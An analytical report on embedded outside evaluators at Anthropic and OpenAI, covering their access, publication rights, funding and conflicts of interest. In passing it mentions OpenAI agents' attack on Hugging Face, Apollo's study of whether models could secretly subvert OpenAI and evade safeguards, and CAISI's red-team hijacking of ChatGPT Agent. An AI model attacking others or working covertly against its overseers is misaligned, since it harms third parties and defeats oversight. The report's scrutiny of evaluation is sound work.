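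| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not reported | Anthropic | Agreed: one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve publication | No regulator; uses AEF-1 |
| METR at OpenAI | METR says it takes no company money | OpenAI | OpenAI chose one training run; METR sets priorities within it | Agreed records only; redaction | No regulator; uses AEF-1 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI | Agreed: four claims about subversion | Pre-approved staff; redaction | No regulator |
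| Transluce at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI | Agreed: OpenAI's own alignment tests | No public results on internal-only models | No regulator; uses AEF-1 |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not reported | OpenAI | Agreed: model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No regulator |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | The company can refuse | Agreed with each company | Whatever the company agrees to | The UK government |

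All six private evaluators need the consent of the company they evaluate. Their other terms differ a good deal, even at the same company.

### Anthropic's terms for Accenture and METR

Anthropic engaged Accenture on 18 September and pays it directly, though Anthropic says it would prefer pooled or government money. The Tribune reported that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators. When Anthropic announced the partnership, it acknowledged that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

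Anthropic and Accenture were already in business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude, and the companies planned to sell a product that would put Anthropic's programming tool at the center of clients' software development. Accenture also advertises a cybersecurity platform that it launched with Anthropic.

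Accenture therefore makes money when businesses adopt Claude. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, Accenture could lose sales as well as the evaluation contract. It has some protection against pressure from Anthropic. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier. It could therefore withstand a dispute with either company. Its clients would also blame it for installing a dangerous product. AI Spectrum India reported that Faculty had worked on safety with OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI before joining Accenture, but this experience doesn't reduce Accenture's incentive to want a good result.

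METR got much better terms from Anthropic on 15 October. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

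The evaluators cannot normally see customer data, legally privileged information or model design. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about model design because evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally share design information when the need is strong enough and the request passes an internal review. The fear is reasonable, since METR agreed to work with OpenAI a month later. Anthropic also keeps the six evaluators separate from the METR researchers who collaborate with it on other projects, and those researchers can't see the embedded team's work.

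Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or safety practices. It can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. Redactions can still remove a lot, as they did from METR's October assessment of Anthropic's research.

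METR's way of publishing reviews makes it easier to see whether a company has persuaded it to change its mind. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, the original and one updated for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Each had an appendix on the review process and the differences between the versions. Readers could compare the two to find any criticism METR had dropped after talking with Anthropic.

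METR is the only evaluator on Anthropic's top tier of access. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but, like METR, can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those on the bottom tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is on the bottom tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has good reason to read such a review before publication, because the details could help someone make a weapon. But it could redact those details without having the power to block the whole review.

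Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison "works against them". He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get rotating teams of examiners, while METR's six people will struggle just to keep up with the internal documents. Bank examiners also have legal authority, and a bank can't choose different ones the next year.

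### OpenAI's terms for its four evaluators

OpenAI announced its agreements on 16 November. Part of the purpose, it said, was to support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four evaluators have quite different jobs:

- METR will look for bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results.
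- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice. Six people will spend four months on this and publish two reports.
- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze what happens inside models during training, mainly so that OpenAI's researchers can fix problems.

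Apollo's published terms are the most detailed. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж* adds that OpenAI may restrict what Apollo sees for security, technical or intellectual property reasons.

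The rules on talking to staff are stricter. OpenAI approves a list of employees whom Apollo can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an approved engineer mentioned that somebody had switched off a safety monitor for two weeks, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

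This rule is defensible because one engineer may be mistaken, and a careful evaluator would want a second source anyway. A formal statement is also harder for OpenAI to disown later. But an employee worried about the company's safety practices is unlikely to speak up if the evaluator has to tell the company first.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, reports complaints from researchers who had expected more. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that the evaluators' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews were important because employees can point out what outsiders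 have missed.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving evaluators statements about things they learn informally. This is a fair answer for a pilot, but it doesn't explain why the pilot should be so much narrower than Altman's promise, especially as Anthropic had given METR broader access a month earlier.

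The sharpest criticism came from people OpenAI had recently fired. Tomek Korbak had been its technical contact for two evaluators that investigated OpenAI agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Mikita Balesni, who was also fired, said that in his last week he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. Both may be bitter about losing their jobs, but Apollo's terms support much of what they say. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the ostensible reason for the dismissals was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was justified, the remaining employees will probably be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

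The same post calls the four evaluators credible and their projects valuable, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Illinois will require auditors to examine this from 2028.

### What an evaluator risks without a fee

An evaluator has access dependence if it needs a company's permission to do its work. Even if the company pays it nothing, the evaluator may soften a report to get access again.

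Depending on a company for access is in some ways like depending on it for fees, because in both cases the company can punish a harsh report without proving it wrong. But lost fees are easier to replace than lost access. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $10 million works equally with two AI companies, and one of them leaves. If the evaluator is funded by their fees, it loses $5 million, which a donor could replace. If it is funded by donations, it keeps the $10 million but loses access to half of what it was set up to study, and no donor can restore that access. Donors may also eventually stop giving if they supported the evaluator because of its access.

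Access dependence is also harder to see than dependence on fees. Relying parties can compare a fee in the evaluator's accounts with its total income, but they can't easily tell how much the evaluator wants access to the next model.

Most of the older evaluators avoided this problem. Consumer magazines buy the lawnmowers they test from shops. In Gujarat, polluting factories had to admit an auditor or risk losing their electricity. A security laboratory depends on the vendor for design documents and special test versions, but a vendor that wants a Common Criteria certificate can't keep the laboratory out.

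The closest precedent is the Buros Center for Testing, which can't review a test unless the publisher sends it. This arrangement works for the center because it deals with many publishers, so offending one does it little harm. METR has only a handful of companies to study, so offending one could do it more harm.

The evidence from AI so far is mixed. After METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited it back, which suggests that an awkward investigation doesn't always lead to exclusion. But METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behavior and asked to analyze internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". OpenAI may have had security reasons, or too few staff to support a larger study. Still, a company that wants to avoid an embarrassing report can keep an evaluator and narrow its work, which attracts much less attention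 than shutting it out.

Anthropic's tiers could create a similar pressure through the prospect of a reward. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the current review. It may simply want to see first whether SecureBio does careful work and keeps secrets. But SecureBio knows that the company it is reviewing will decide whether to move it to a higher tier.

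Government evaluators have the same problem, even though taxpayers pay for them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, as voluntary. It also reports a case in which access worked well. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. By combining them with another kind of attack, CAISI succeeded about half the time in taking control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI was happy to publicize this, but a flaw that engineers can fix is probably the easiest kind of bad news for a company to accept. An evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release has more reason to worry about not being invited back.

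### What the open letter and AEF-1 require

The public letter of 18 September, which the AI Evaluator Forum published, tries to deal with both fees and access. It sets five minimum conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. AI companies don't own them, govern them, do other significant business with them or pay them according to their findings.
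2. Each company embeds several organizations with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourages them to report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redactions are subject to a time limit and protect only intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
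4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture appears to fail the first condition, because the two companies have other significant business. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to meeting all five. OpenAI embeds several organizations, as the second condition requires, but its list of approved employees is hard to reconcile with the fifth.

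Only the fourth condition directly addresses an evaluator's fear of losing future work, but it would be difficult to enforce. A company can nearly always find another reason not to renew an agreement, such as a change of priorities or a shortage of staff. The fixed term suggested earlier would protect an evaluator better than a promise not to retaliate.

Some signatories, including staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio, could get more work and better terms if companies accepted the letter. They signed in a personal capacity, alongside people with no evaluation business to promote, such as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

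The letter cites AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, as an example of how to make such conditions more precise. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators. Joe Bak-Coleman argues that it allows conflicts of interest that ordinary scientific journals would catch.

| Clause of AEF-1 | What it requires | Bak-Coleman's objection |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under evaluation has no organizational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor of that company may control the evaluator |
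| 2.3 | The evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it | |
| 2.4 | The evaluator discloses relevant conflicts of interest | Family, friends and colleagues get too little scrutiny |
| 2.4(3) | The disclosure covers a competitor's shares in the evaluator | Donors' own stakes in AI companies can stay hidden |
| 2.4(5) | The checklist asks whether staff also work for the company or its direct competitors | It leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and job offers |

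As he points out, AEF-1 also does nothing about future access. It's hard to see how a standard for evaluators could, because an evaluator can disclose that it hopes to return, but only the company or the law can guarantee it access.

### Jobs and donations

Bak-Coleman's best example of a career conflict comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist truthfully recorded that nobody on the team worked for the company at the time. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures section for the talks, so METR had told its readers about them. AEF-1 didn't require that disclosure, so another evaluator could meet the standard without mentioning such talks.

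He gives two other cases. A former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report that covered OpenAI, but his previous job didn't appear in the report's checklist. A former consultant to OpenAI later co-wrote a Transluce report on one of the models he had contributed to. Neither case shows that anyone made a finding more favorable, but readers would want to know about both. For comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks researchers to declare competing interests from the previous four years.

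Ownership creates further conflicts. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now examining OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds its shares, it would have something to gain from Goodfire embarrassing OpenAI. Goodfire may also have a reason to please OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion. Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi. It might decline again, but its shareholders might want to keep a sale possible.

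Donations are harder to judge. Transluce, a nonprofit, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 percent of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6 percent from OpenAI employees, all from their personal money and with no restrictions on its use. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers, and says it had done no paid evaluations as of 3 November 2026, when it last updated the policy. It may accept payment in future but promises to disclose it. It holds no shares in AI developers and bars people from evaluating a developer they work for or have a significant financial interest in.

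This is unusually open, and it lets readers ask sensible questions. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company may lose money if Transluce criticizes Anthropic and gain if it criticizes OpenAI, whose tests Transluce is now assessing. Thirty-eight percent is a lot of revenue to receive from the staff of two companies it might evaluate, even if no single donation is large enough to matter. The donors probably gave because they care about AI safety. The policy also counts donors as employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated in April wouldn't be included in the 32 percent, even if all the money came from Anthropic shares.

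Bak-Coleman thinks the whole field has this problem. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. In his first post, he maps these connections but doesn't show that they changed any report, which he says isn't the point. He cites METR's own policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details of a conflict would trust an assessment materially less.

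David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, made a narrower charge about METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, AFP reported. That rules out the most obvious way for Anthropic to influence it. But an investor in Anthropic is usually neither an AI company nor one of its executives, so METR could accept a large grant from one without breaking its own rule. To answer the charge fully, METR would have to say how much of its funding comes from people or foundations with substantial holdings in AI companies.

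After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved in the forum directed him to AEF-1, which led to his second post. He expected others to reply that some of the billionaires had moved their shares into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer would help, because the donor could no longer get richer from a good report. But if the share price fell, a charity with $1 billion of Anthropic shares would have less to give away, and the evaluators it supports might receive less. Selling the shares and holding a mix of other investments would address this more thoroughly.

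### Can such a small field afford strict rules?

The strongest argument for tolerating these ties is that almost everyone in this small field has them. Excluding everyone who has them might leave only evaluators who are above suspicion but miss faults in the systems they test.

How many specialists this would exclude depends on the rule. Suppose there are 300 specialists, and 200 of them have worked for one of five AI companies in the past four years, 40 at each. A rule that bars anyone with a recent job in the industry leaves 100 people. If the rule bars people only from evaluating their former employer, 260 are available for each company. But the second rule lets people who recently left OpenAI evaluate its competitor Anthropic, which is close to Bak-Coleman's concern.

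He mentions a compromise from medicine, where American heart specialists with ties to a company that has a competing product can help discuss treatment guidelines but can't vote on the affected recommendations. An AI evaluator could similarly let former employees design tests and explain what they know about a company's systems, while people without such ties wrote the conclusions. In the example, all 300 specialists could contribute and 100 of them could have the final say. The conclusions would still depend partly on what the other 200 chose to point out, but readers would have more reason to trust the results.

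The shortage of experts is a much weaker defense for some of the other conflicts. An evaluator doesn't become more skilled when its staff discuss jobs at the company it is assessing. It could ask them not to do this during an assessment or for six months afterwards, and the company could agree not to approach them. This would put some people off, since AI companies pay well, but the evaluator wouldn't have to dismiss any current staff. The shortage doesn't explain why an evaluator's owner should be selling the product either, since Faculty had its expertise before it belonged to Accenture, which sells Claude. Accenture can, however, offer size, which METR's six people lack.

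Evaluators don't need donations from people with AI money to be competent, but they do need to pay salaries. If Transluce had refused donations from AI company employees in 2025, it would have lost more than a third of its revenue. A strict ban would therefore require another source of money first, such as the pools that several groups have proposed. Disclosure costs much less and could start immediately. Evaluators could publish the percentage of their funding that comes from AI company employees, as Transluce does, and could also include former employees and large investors.

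Strict rules could also concentrate the work among fewer evaluators. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned that a handful of entities shouldn't control the oversight. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If tighter rules disqualified most other evaluators, anything METR got wrong or missed would affect what the public knows about both companies. Training new evaluators from outside the industry would reduce this concentration, but they would need practice on real systems, and for now the AI companies decide who gets it.
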